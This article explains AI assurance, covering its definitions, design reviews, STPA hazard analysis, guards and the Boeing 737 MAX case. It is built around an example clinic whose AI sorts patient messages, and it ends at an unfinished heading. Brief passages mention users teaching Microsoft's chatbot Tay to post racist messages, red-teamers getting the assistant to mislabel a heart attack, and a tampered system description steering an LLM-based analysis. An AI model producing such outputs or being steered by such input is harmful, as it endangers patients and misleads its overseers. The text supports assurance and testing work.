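# AI assurance: high-level design review and component-level analysis of AI systems

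## What AI assurance is and what counts as it

AI assurance is the practice of gathering evidence about an AI system, judging that evidence against stated criteria, and telling the people who rely on the system how far they can trust it. The person or body that does this work, called the assessor, may belong to the organisation that built the system or come from outside it. An assessment can range from an afternoon with the design documents and a few interviews to months of specialist testing of the data, the model, the surrounding software and the hardware.

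AI assurance is needed because the people who rely on an AI model, such as a hospital manager or an insurer, can rarely inspect it and might not know what to look for if they could. They therefore depend on someone else's assessment. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), a report from what was then the UK government's advisory body on data ethics, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. People sometimes trust a system that does not deserve it, and take on risks they have not noticed. They also sometimes distrust systems that do deserve trust, and lose the benefit. Assurance should make trust match trustworthiness, which involves a problem of information (does the system deserve trust?) and a problem of communication (can the people who rely on it understand the answer?). On this view, an assessment that advises against using a system is still successful assurance.

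In an invented example, a clinic receives 200,000 patient messages a year, of which 4,000 are truly urgent, and uses an AI assistant to sort them into urgent and routine. A language model, software trained on large amounts of text, reads and labels each message. A guard, a simpler and better understood component that checks another component's work, uses fixed rules to look for warning phrases such as "chest pain". Nurses then answer the sorted messages. The model, its training data and the guard are components. The system is these components together with the nurses and the procedures they follow at this particular clinic. A wrongly sorted message does little harm if a nurse reads it within the hour but may do a great deal if it waits until Monday, and examining the model alone can't show which will happen.

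### Competing definitions

Definitions of AI assurance overlap but differ slightly. In the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), assurance "measures, evaluates and communicates the trustworthiness of AI systems". Measuring means collecting quantitative or qualitative data on how the system works. Evaluating means weighing its risks and effects, for instance against benchmarks in a standard. Communicating covers anything from an internal dashboard to a public certificate. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the same three verbs.

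The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) emphasises argument, saying in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* that assurance provides "a compelling case for the trustworthiness of the system or the algorithm". The case must include the results of trying to make the system misbehave, and Dstl thinks anyone who finds no negative evidence has probably not looked hard enough.

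MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for government agencies, has a more managerial definition. Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Assurance Landscape*, give it as "discovering, assessing, and managing risk throughout the life cycle" of a system, so that the system works well for the people with a stake in it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, adopt an engineer's version: assurance covers whatever methods people use to "evaluate and assure expected properties" of a system or its parts, again across the whole life cycle. (With "assure" sitting inside the definition of assurance, some of the work remains undone.)

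All of these writers want evidence about whether the system will behave as people expect, and none thinks a single test at launch is enough. They disagree about where assurance ends. For the UK government, it ends when the findings have been communicated to their audience, and for Dstl, when the case is strong enough to convince. MITRE's definition also includes managing the risk, and Kim and colleagues likewise want assessors to keep working with the people around a system to reduce risk.

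*A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) proposes a still more demanding definition, in which assurance is a process *ensuring* that a system's outcomes are valid, explainable to a layperson, unbiased and fair, among other qualities. Dstl half-jokingly calls this "ensurance" and distinguishes it from assurance, which it says guarantees nothing. Dstl's position is stronger, because if assurance had to ensure fairness, a careful assessment that exposed an unfair system would not count as assurance.

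Sources disagree about the term's origin. The UK government and CDEI trace it to accountancy. Ward and colleagues trace it to software assurance and quality assurance, while Batarseh and colleagues write that conventional software engineering has rarely used the word. Ward and colleagues also reviewed about 50 documents that contained some scheme for AI assurance, and repeatedly found conflicting definitions or none at all. The two proposed origins may explain part of this disagreement, because an accountant reports to an outsider who has a decision to make, whereas a quality engineer wants to improve the product.

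In the narrower sense, AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence about an AI system so that others can know how far to trust it. This definition is useful in practice because it separates judging a system from fixing it. Managing the risk is then a separate task that uses the results of the assurance work.

### The five elements of an assurance engagement

Accountants have spelled out most exactly what a piece of assurance work must contain. Their international standard for subjects other than past financial accounts, ISAE 3000, appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). Under this standard, a practitioner (the assessor, in the terms used above) tries to collect enough good evidence to state a conclusion that should raise other people's confidence in the result of a measurement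 or evaluation. CDEI lists five elements of such work: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion.

The three parties are a responsible party who answers for the thing under assessment, a practitioner who examines it, and at least one intended user other than the responsible party. They need not come from three organisations. ICAEW's *The five elements*, a guide from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, allows for a firm whose managers answer for an operation while its board uses the report. The subject matter must be identifiable and definite enough for assessors to measure consistently. "Our AI" is too vague, but "the message assistant in its March configuration, as the clinic's nurses use it" would probably be definite enough.

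The result of an assessment depends on its criteria, which are the benchmarks for the judgement. Under ISAE 3000, criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the intended users should be able to see them. In the standard's example, one assessor might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months, and they could reach different results for the same business. In the clinic example, if the criterion is the share of messages sorted correctly, a program that labels every message routine scores 98%, because 196,000 of the 200,000 are routine, but it misses all 4,000 urgent ones. Under the standard, criteria that are unsuitable for a thorough engagement are also unsuitable for a light one, which matters for quick reviews.

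Evidence must be sufficient in quantity, and it must be relevant and reliable enough to be appropriate. Ten thousand test messages in English do not make up for having none in the other languages the clinic's patients write in. At the end, the practitioner writes a conclusion and explains its basis. The conclusion is not certain, because practitioners test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive but not conclusive.

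Consulting falls outside this scheme because the adviser and client agree the scope, and the work is generally for the client alone. So do what accountants call agreed-upon procedures, in which the practitioner carries out a list of checks and reports the facts without drawing a conclusion. The accountants' code of ethics also lists self-review as a threat to independence, which is a difficulty for the broader definitions of AI assurance. An assessor who rewrites the clinic guard's list of phrases and later assesses the guard is reviewing their own work, though their conclusion may well be right.

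Assurance requires criteria that its users can read, but these don't have to come from a published technical standard. ICAEW accepts criteria designed for particular users. The UK government's statement that "without standards we have advice, not assurance" is therefore too strict if taken literally.

### Four candidates for assurance

Consider how four common kinds of reassurance fare against the five elements.

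A benchmark score is the result of running a model on a fixed set of tasks. *Audit Cards* (2025) classes benchmarks as evaluations, the underlying assessments that people run on a model during an audit. The score is therefore only evidence. It covers the model but not the rest of the clinic's system. It has a scale but usually no pass mark for a particular job, and nobody has drawn a conclusion from it on anyone's behalf. If the supplier reports that the clinic's model answers 90% of medical exam questions correctly, the clinic still has to work out what that implies about how the model will handle a worried parent's three-line message at night.

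In a red-team exercise, people attack a system, or the assumptions behind it, to find out how it fails. This produces the negative evidence that Dstl asks for. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), a report on red-teaming the assumptions behind companies' strategic decisions, states that a finding establishes how good the evidence for an assumption is and under what conditions the assumption may fail, but not compliance, safety or legality. Red-team exercises often lack criteria for judging their findings. Suppose a team gets the clinic's assistant to label a heart attack as routine in three tries out of 500. That is valuable to know, but whether three is tolerable depends on a threshold that somebody has to set beforehand. With a threshold, a named audience and a written conclusion, the same exercise could form the core of an assurance engagement.

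A signed-off design review can count as assurance, depending on what the reviewer documents. Suppose a senior engineer from another department reads the clinic's plans, interviews two nurses and signs. If the engineer has written down the criteria, the evidence and a conclusion addressed to the clinic's board, all five elements are there, even though nobody has run the software. The evidence would still have to be sufficient for the conclusion, and interviews with two nurses may not be enough. If there is only a name on an approval form, the board knows little more than that someone agreed. In both cases the subject matter is the design, so the review can support the claim that the plan includes a sensible check on the model's mistakes, but not the claim that the check works.

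A company's own safety statement fails the accountants' test because no separate practitioner has examined it. The statement can, however, be the subject of such an examination. In what ISAE 3000 calls an attestation engagement, one party makes the measurement or claim, and a separate practitioner concludes whether it is free from material misstatement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) bases part of its proposal on this pattern, with outside auditors verifying the safety and security claims of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems.

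Standards bodies are more willing to count a company's own statement as assurance. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, treats a supplier's own "declaration" as a form of attestation that conveys assurance, provided it rests on a review showing that the product meets specified requirements. Whether a company's statement counts therefore depends partly on which tradition one follows, but neither accepts an unsupported promise.

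### Neighbouring terms

Batarseh and colleagues warn that writers may have used "validation", "verification", "testing" and "assurance" interchangeably. The table below follows Dstl for the first four terms and for insurance, and ISO/IEC for audit and certification.

| Term | Meaning | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A pass-or-fail check of one specific function | Does the guard catch the phrase "chest pain"? |
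| Evaluation | An overall judgement from several tests and experimental use | How well does the assistant sort a month of real messages? |
| Verification | A check against the specification | Does the guard contain every phrase on the agreed list? |
| Validation | A check against the user's need | Do patients with urgent problems get an answer in time? |
| Audit | An objective examination of how far something meets requirements set in advance | Did staff follow the clinic's rule on reviewing missed urgent messages? |
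| Certification | A third party's statement that something meets specified requirements | An outside body certifies the assistant against a published standard |
| Insurance | Protection, often financial, against the effects of a possible bad event | A policy pays out after a missed emergency |

A system can pass verification and still fail validation. The clinic's guard might contain exactly the phrases on the agreed list, and so pass verification, but miss patients who describe their heart attacks in other words. Sources also define the two terms differently. For ISO/IEC, verification confirms that a claim about what has already happened is true, and validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Batarseh and colleagues adopt a definition of validation as a check against specified requirements, which is close to what Dstl calls verification. When a supplier reports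 that it has "validated" a model, it is therefore useful to ask what it checked the model against.

In accreditation, a third party attests that a certifying body is competent and impartial. Insurance differs from both certification and accreditation because a policy compensates for harm without establishing how likely the harm was. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits could give insurers the risk data they need before they will cover AI.

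### Process and product evidence

Dstl divides assurance evidence into two kinds. Process evidence covers how people developed the system, such as how they labelled the training data and who approved changes. Product evidence covers the finished system and comes mostly from testing it.

Testing can yield high-quality information, but within narrow limits of scope and time. According to Dstl, a test mainly supports confidence in one specific combination of algorithm, data and hardware, so a change to any of them requires new testing. Process evidence may carry over better from one version to the next, but it is indirect. An assessor has to show both that a good process exists and that people followed it. A supplier's track record or professional accreditation adds limited further assurance.

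Kim and colleagues collect both kinds of evidence by interviewing the people around a system and inspecting its data, models and experimental results. They acknowledge that they have not established that a better process causes better outcomes. They rely on the widely accepted premise that it does, and think that testing it properly would take long studies across many fields. The premise is a reasonable working assumption, but it is a poor substitute for measuring outcomes. If the clinic's supplier has immaculate development records but no test results on urgent messages, more records won't show how well the system handles those messages. A good test result without development records is also insufficient, because nobody can tell whether next month's version will do as well.

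### First-, second- and third-party assessors

ISO/IEC classifies assessors by their relation to what they assess. A first-party assessor provides the thing being assessed or is itself being assessed. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in it, as a buyer does, and ISO/IEC also includes consumer groups and some regulators in this category. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its direction still counts as first-party, because the provider controls the work.

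Whether an assessment is first-party or second-party depends on what is being assessed. When the clinic tests the language model before buying it, it acts as a second party. But the system also includes the clinic's own nurses and procedures, so the clinic is a provider of the system, and its assessment of the whole system is first-party, however sceptical its staff may be about the supplier.

Writers on AI often use "third-party" more loosely. Kim and colleagues apply it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which on its face would include other employees of the same company. *AI auditing* (2024) accepts a company's own employees as auditors if they are adequately separate from the builders, or if the audit process is distinct from the engineering. Brundage and colleagues are much stricter, and want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to observe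 a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry. They also note that insiders have full access but a conflict of interest, while outsiders without that conflict often lack the access they need to judge the risk. An auditor's independence is therefore of limited use unless the company also grants access.

### "Audit" and "assurance"

Kim and colleagues treat audit as one major element of assurance. In their usage, an audit examines outcomes, mainly after a system is in use, to find fault. Assurance also examines the process, continues throughout the life cycle and aims at improvement. The UK government's 2025 roadmap similarly treats auditing as a specialism within a wider assurance profession.

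Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to cover nearly everything that Kim and colleagues reserve for assurance. The auditors they describe would examine a company's practices as well as its products, and would keep monitoring the company's systems as they change. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) also describes audits as assessing systems throughout their life cycle. *AI auditing* defines an audit by its purpose of accountability, which means the findings have to inform some judgement with consequences.

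Kim and colleagues acknowledge that earlier writers used "audit" in the broad sense. They present their choice of "assurance" as more proactive, since audits have a reputation for being punitive. They also report that in accounting, an audit checks a business's records, while assurance examines the processes behind them. The standard ISAE 3000 gives this distinction little support. It covers assurance engagements "other than audits or reviews" of past financial information, so an audit is one type of assurance engagement, and its definition of assurance applies to any suitable subject matter, whether a process or a result.

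*Auditing of AI* (2024) warns that without a shared understanding of what auditing means, claims that a system has been audited are hard to verify and may even make harms worse. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that examine how the parts of a system work together. They kept 58, nearly two thirds of which conceptualised or proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. The proposals took more than 28 forms, including scorecards, simulations, mobile applications and plug-ins. A buyer therefore learns very little from the word "audited" alone. The five elements are a better guide: who looked, at what, by which criteria, on what evidence and with what conclusion.

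### From a sense-check to months of analysis

Assessments that contain all five elements still differ greatly in depth. A design review is at the light end. The assessor checks whether a system's purpose, structure and safeguards make sense, mainly by reading documents and interviewing people. At the clinic, the assessor might read the plans and ask a nurse what happens to a "routine" message that arrives at five on a Friday. People often call this a sense-check, an everyday term that no published standard appears to define, so an assessor who offers one should state what it involved.

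Component-level analysis, the detailed testing or inspection of individual components, is the most thorough kind of assessment. The assessor might run thousands of labelled messages through the clinic's model, check the guard's rules line by line, and search the training data for groups of patients who hardly appear in it. Accountants similarly distinguish limited from reasonable assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI, with auditors relying less on the company's word at each higher level. More assurance requires more evidence, as Dstl notes, and this raises the cost.

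CDEI describes a range of assurance techniques, from impact assessments, which rely on expert judgement about uncertain future harms, to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system satisfies a requirement. A technique's place in this range reflects how precisely its subject can be measured, and has little to do with depth, meaning how hard the assessor looks. For example, an impact assessment can be long and searching, and a proof about one short rule in the clinic's guard might be quick.

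A detailed analysis can also leave out most of the system. Davis and colleagues cite a finding by Rismani and colleagues that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. If assessors at the clinic had the same focus, they would learn a lot about the language model and almost nothing about what the nurses do when it puts a message in the wrong pile.

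## How a high-level design review works

A design review begins with a written description of the whole service, including the people whom model-focused testing leaves out. Reviews of AI systems seem to have no standard order of steps, but most of the questions come from safety engineering, whose engineers have long reviewed the designs of aircraft and nuclear plants.

### What the assessor receives, asks and reports

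The assessor needs a statement of the system's purpose, a list of its users, a diagram of how the components connect, a list of safeguards and a description of the planned setting, which is easy to neglect. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. The domain describes the specific conditions a system is designed for, which might be motorways in daylight and good weather for a car, or written messages in English from registered adult patients for the clinic's system. Khlaaf argues that without such limits nobody can evaluate the risk of a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible applications.

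Khlaaf also separates system requirements, which express what people want the system to do, from safety requirements, which limit the harm it may cause while doing it. For example, "Sort every message within a minute" is a system requirement, and "No urgent message waits more than an hour for a nurse" is a safety requirement. A system could meet the first and still repeatedly breach the second.

The assessor then asks what could go wrong for a patient, what would stop a model's mistake from causing that harm, and what the design assumes about the people involved. It also helps to ask, for each output in the diagram, what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. These prompts come from HAZOP, an established hazard analysis method. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical software, suggest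 extra prompts for AI, such as whether an output "is a lie" or "is biased".

At the end, the assessor reports the hazards, any missing safeguards, the conditions under which people may use the system, and a decision to stop, proceed or look deeper. Stopping makes sense if no feasible safeguard would contain the harm. Looking deeper makes sense when the conclusion depends on something the assessor can't learn from documents, such as how often the model makes mistakes.

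### The eight steps of critical-systems engineering

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reduce the traditional engineering of critical systems, such as autopilots, to eight steps. They do not say which steps a short review can cover, but this follows fairly directly from what each step produces.

| Step | What engineers do | What a design review can examine |
|---|---|---|
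| 1. Environment | Describe the world around the system, including people and other systems | Whether the description matches the real setting |
| 2. System requirements | State what effects the system should have on that world | Whether they serve the stated purpose |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Identify circumstances that could lead to harm | Whether the list has gaps |
| 4. Safety requirements | Set constraints and acceptable failure rates | Whether they are clear enough to check |
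| 5. Requirements validation | Establish that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards | All of it, at least in outline |
| 6. System specification | Describe how the system will work | The guard and the procedures, but rarely the inside of a learned model |
| 7. Implementation and verification | Build the system and show that it satisfies the safety requirements | Only the plan for doing so |
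| 8. Assurance case | Argue from evidence that the whole is safe enough | The logic of the argument, but not whether the evidence is true |

Engineers repeat the early steps several times because a remedy can create a new hazard. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, someone who adds a fire suppression system to an electronics bay must then consider what happens if that system fails. At the clinic, a guard that moves too many messages into the urgent pile would delay the ones that are actually urgent.

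Bloomfield and Rushby consider steps 3, 5 and 8 the most important, most difficult and most prone to failure. They criticise even "guaranteed safe AI", a research proposal that aims to provide quantitative guarantees of a system's safety, because it explicitly addresses only steps 1, 4 and 7.

### Where to draw the system boundary

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but does not certify software separately. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that hazards lie in a system's environment, so nobody can judge whether software is safe without knowing what function it performs, in which aircraft and in what conditions. A command that lowers an aircraft's nose by a few degrees may be harmless at cruising height and fatal just after take-off. The FAA's approach still leaves room for general standards of good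 software development, much as aircraft makers expect parts to be made of good metal. Bloomfield and Rushby think much of the discussion about assuring AI software stays at this general level.

They also warn that engineers cause failures by drawing the boundary around only the equipment or the algorithm, leaving out the people and organisations that deliver the service. The clinic's boundary should include the nurses and their weekend rota, and probably the supplier, who may be able to change the model overnight.

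A boundary that includes everything would make the review endless. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes a practical boundary that encloses only the parts over which designers, engineers or automated controllers have some control. In its example, a company repairing a roof can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's. Similarly, the clinic's patients fall outside the boundary because the clinic can't control how they describe their symptoms. They still belong in the description of the environment, and the design has to cope with whatever they write.

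### The case for design-level work: the Boeing 737 MAX

Bloomfield and Rushby base their main argument for attending to the early steps on the history of aircraft accidents. They write that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification (step 7), even though verification usually relies on fairly elementary methods, mainly code review, automated code analysis, and testing. They attribute all modern aircraft failures to flaws in requirements validation (step 5), which may trace back to steps 1 to 4. If they are right, people could in principle find the deadliest errors before anyone writes code. They cite no dataset, so the claim is best read as the judgement of two experienced insiders.

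Their example is MCAS, a software function on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by moving part of the tail to bring the nose down. It relied on a single sensor to measure that angle. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* notes that the aircraft had no safeguard to stop MCAS from activating if the sensor failed.

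*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, describes the two crashes that followed. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS commanded the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few commands. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people.

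Software that lowers the nose whenever the sensor reads too high can pass verification because it meets its requirements, but here the requirements were the problem. The FAA (2022) listed reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue in the summary of its own review, followed by MCAS's repeated commands and the extent of its control over the tail. A reviewer could have seen all three issues in an accurate description of the design.

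Boeing had carried out a hazard analysis, but it classed unintended activation of MCAS as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would promptly recognise and counter it. According to the NTSB, Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would have moved it, but did not simulate the faulty sensor behind the movement. On the real flights, the sensor fault also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to diagnose several problems at once instead of the single one the simulator pilots faced.

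The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that nobody had assessed MCAS as one complete function. Boeing had spread the safety analysis over several documents and reused parts from an earlier model of the aircraft. The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The eventual fix was largely a design change. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* reports that both sensors must now agree or MCAS switches off, and that Boeing limited MCAS's overall authority.

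The case supports Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that a fatal fault can be visible in a design, although the single sensor is much easier to notice after two crashes than before. People doing design-level work missed the fault because they tested an assumption under conditions that made it look true.

### How far the argument carries over to learned models

The historical argument depends on aviation being good at verification. Bloomfield and Rushby describe its verification methods as slow and expensive but well understood, so it isn't surprising that few accidents come from the faults they are meant to catch. An industry with weaker verification might have a very different accident record.

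Learned models put AI developers in that weaker position. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that the specification of a learned component is in effect its data, which can never cover every combination of inputs. Training also tends to favour common cases over rare ones, and a model may learn the wrong pattern from its examples. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. At the clinic, the messages that matter most are rare, since only 2% are urgent.

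Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. They say that steps 6 and 7 are difficult for learned components because engineers don't know in detail how these work, and in their dependability report they describe current AI as unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failure. Steps 1 to 5 are also difficult for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications. The model's maker doesn't know where people will use it, so application developers have to do those steps themselves. The clinic is therefore better placed than its supplier to judge the consequences of a missed message.

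The argument partly applies to AI systems. Bad requirements can make an AI system fail, just as they did with MCAS, so the early steps still deserve attention. But while an aircraft reviewer can reasonably expect later verification to catch most software errors, the reviewer of an AI system can't expect the same for the model. They should assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and ask how the rest of the system handles its errors.

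### Finding hazards with STPA

Engineers using older methods of hazard analysis, such as failure mode and effects analysis, consider how each part of a system might fail. Khlaaf objects that these methods suit hardware, which fails randomly at measurable rates, whereas software failures come from the design and recur until someone changes it. The methods also miss accidents in which no part fails, because, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes, a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly.

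Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks instead for inadequate control. Rismani and colleagues describe four steps, which work as follows at the clinic.

Analysts first identify the losses that people want to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them, and the system boundary. For example, the loss might be serious harm to a patient, and the hazard might be an urgent message that nobody has read. Analysts can then turn each hazard into a constraint that rules it out, such as "an urgent message must not go unread". *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints this way for advanced AI.

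Next, they draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with arrows for commands running one way and arrows for feedback running the other. The assistant controls the order in which nurses see messages, and the clinic's manager controls the nurses' rota. If there is no feedback arrow from the nurses to the people who maintain the assistant, those people won't hear about its mistakes.

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. A controller can fail to act, act when it shouldn't, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or act for too long or too briefly. The assistant might never mark a message about a heart attack as urgent, or mark so many trivial messages as urgent that the message about the heart attack has to wait. It might apply the right label after the nurse has gone home, or remove it too soon because the patient has written again to say thank you.

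Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen, for instance because of missing feedback or a controller's incorrect model of the situation, and write safety requirements to prevent it.

In *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) applied STPA to a language-processing tool at their own organisation, the Aerospace Corporation. Managers there write weekly reports about their customers. One model picks out passages with a negative tone, and a second compares them across customers. If two passages are at least 65% similar, the tool flags a possible shared risk for a person to review. The analysts identified 13 control structures and more than 150 ways losses could arise, and proposed over 100 mitigations.

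Many of these mitigations concerned staffing, training, procedures and peer review. The first hazard on the analysts' list was that managers might leave bad news out of their reports. No test of either model would reveal this, because the models can only process what managers write. The study shows that STPA can produce a broad list for a fairly modest AI tool, but not how much harm the mitigations would prevent. The analysts report no comparison with a simpler method.

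Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, also found that the method could identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. The main obstacle is usually the labour it requires. To prepare for a case study of a tool that warns of sepsis in premature babies, Rismani and colleagues used a preliminary meeting and a published paper. For a case study of an automated insulin system, they held monthly meetings for eight months. Some analysts now give part of the work to language models, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) warns that this creates new hazards, such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis. In an afternoon, an assessor can draw one control diagram and check its most important arrows for the four kinds of unsafe action.

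### Guards and defence in depth

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards for tasks where producing a good answer is hard but checking it is simpler. Suppose an AI flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the aircraft's position and take over if it reaches the edge, and nobody has to understand how the AI chooses its route. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to monitoring an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate, without a detailed model of its insides.

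Defence in depth means arranging several different protections so that no single fault leads to disaster. Nuclear power stations usually have an operating system that runs the plant, a limitation system that intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system that stops it if safety limits are broken. The shutdown system provides the strong assurance. The limitation system is useful mainly because it reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

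A guard can only protect against what it can detect. In their dependability report, Bloomfield and Rushby compare several designs for self-driving vehicles, including one in which a conventional guard checks the AI's actions against the AI's own model of the road. If the AI misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is absent from that model, and even a correctly written guard will let the car drive on. An assessor can look for this weakness in minutes by tracing each guard's inputs back to their source on the diagram.

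Independence also matters in how guardrails are made. A telecoms practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) argued that one AI system should generate the AI and another, independent one should generate its guardrails, just as developers should not be the only testers of their own work. Even separately made components can fail on the same difficult cases, so a design diagram that shows them as separate does not prove that they fail independently.

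Simple guards also tend to be crude. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a car's main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. If the clinic's guard treats every mention of "chest" as an emergency, nurses may soon learn to ignore it.

### Trusting the architecture or trusting the model

Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach the dependability perspective, which means trusting the AI as little as possible and drawing confidence from the guards and other layers around it. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which means seeking confidence in the model itself through careful training, adjustment and testing. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they describe the same choice as "safe use of AI" versus "safe AI", and they firmly prefer the first. Elsewhere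 they say that mitigating a model's risks by adjusting the model is like having a fox guard the henhouse.

A design review is much more informative under the dependability perspective, because the assessor can examine the documented architecture. If a system's safety depends on the model behaving well, the assessor can do little more than ask what evidence there is that it does.

The preference for architecture is harder to act on when AI does more of the system's work. A self-driving car contains plenty of conventional engineering that can be used to build guards. But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that when a language model provides most of a system's functions, checking its work will probably require more AI, and that for general office tasks it is difficult even to specify a correct result. They accept that both perspectives have merit and that real systems fall between them.

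The clinic also falls between them. Its guard can find the words "chest pain", but a patient may write "my arm feels heavy and I can't stop sweating", and the clinic bought the model to recognise the danger in messages like that. For these messages, the clinic has to trust the model or have a nurse read the routine pile soon enough to catch any emergency the model missed.

### An afternoon at the clinic

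Suppose the clinic's assessor has one afternoon, the system diagram, the guard's phrase list, the nurses' rota and half an hour with a nurse.

The diagram shows that the guard reads the model's one-line summary of each message, not the full message. If the model condenses "chest pain since lunch" to "unwell after eating", the guard can't flag the chest pain. The remedy is to send the guard the patient's original words.

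According to the rota, an on-call nurse reads the urgent pile at weekends, but nobody opens the routine pile between 5 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday, which is 63 of the week's 168 hours. If messages arrive evenly, about 1,500 of the year's 4,000 urgent messages come in during that gap, and any that the system wrongly labels routine could wait until Monday. The plans assume that a nurse will notice a wrongly sorted message within an hour. Like Boeing's assumption about pilots, this may hold in a demonstration but fail in real use.

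The assessor then tries the HAZOP prompts and asks what happens if the model's label is absent. A message without a label appears in neither pile, so nobody would see it. The phrase list is only in English, although some patients write in other languages. The nurse adds that when she finds an urgent message in the routine pile she just deals with it, so the clinic has no record of how often this happens. She also expects some patients to discover that "chest pain" gets a quick reply and to start using it for repeat prescriptions. This misuse would slow the response to real emergencies.

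The assessor did all of this without running the software. The assessor advises the clinic not to launch until the guard reads original messages, unlabelled messages go to the urgent pile, and someone checks the routine pile at weekends. As a condition of use, messages in other languages should go straight to a nurse. The assessor also recommends a deeper analysis to find out how many urgent messages the model labels as routine, which can't be determined from the documents.

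### What a design review cannot find

Even after these repairs, the model could still mislabel many urgent messages. If it mislabels 1% of them, it puts 40 a year at risk before the guard and the nurses catch any, and if it mislabels 20%, it puts 800 at risk. The diagram would look the same in both cases. According to the National Academies, medical imaging systems trained on data from a university hospital often perform worse at a hospital with a different mix of patients. An assessor can ask where the clinic's supplier got its training messages, and a worrying answer would justify more work, but the assessor would need to test the model to find out how large the problem is.

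Documents can also describe an earlier version of the system. Boeing's safety assessment covered MCAS up to Revision C of its software requirements, which made it act only at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds in Revision D, and it certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after the change to low speeds and left their classification unchanged. Even so, someone who relied on the written assessment would have been judging an earlier and milder MCAS. At the clinic, the rota might list a Saturday check that the nurses stopped doing months ago. Asking for version numbers and looking at last Saturday's records would reveal some of these discrepancies, though an assessor can't check everything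 this way in an afternoon.

A design review can miss hazards that nobody imagines. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that hazard analysis is not an exact science, and they describe an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian, who was thrown under a self-driving taxi and dragged for several yards. They doubt that any test set would have included such an event, and a design review would probably have missed it too. But they think Microsoft should have anticipated that users would teach its chatbot Tay to post racist messages, which took less than a day. They suggest asking how a careless or malicious person would behave in a similar situation.

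An assessor can't list unknown hazards but can ask the clinic to watch for their effects. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a system is departing from what its designers assumed. For a self-driving car, one indicator might be how often it comes within a metre of a pedestrian. For the clinic, it could be a weekly count of urgent messages that nurses find in the routine pile, whatever the cause.

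## How component-level analysis works

To find out how often the clinic's model labels an urgent message as routine, someone has to run it on messages that nurses have already labelled and count the mistakes. This is component-level analysis, which takes different forms for the data, the model, the surrounding software and the computing hardware.

### Training and test data

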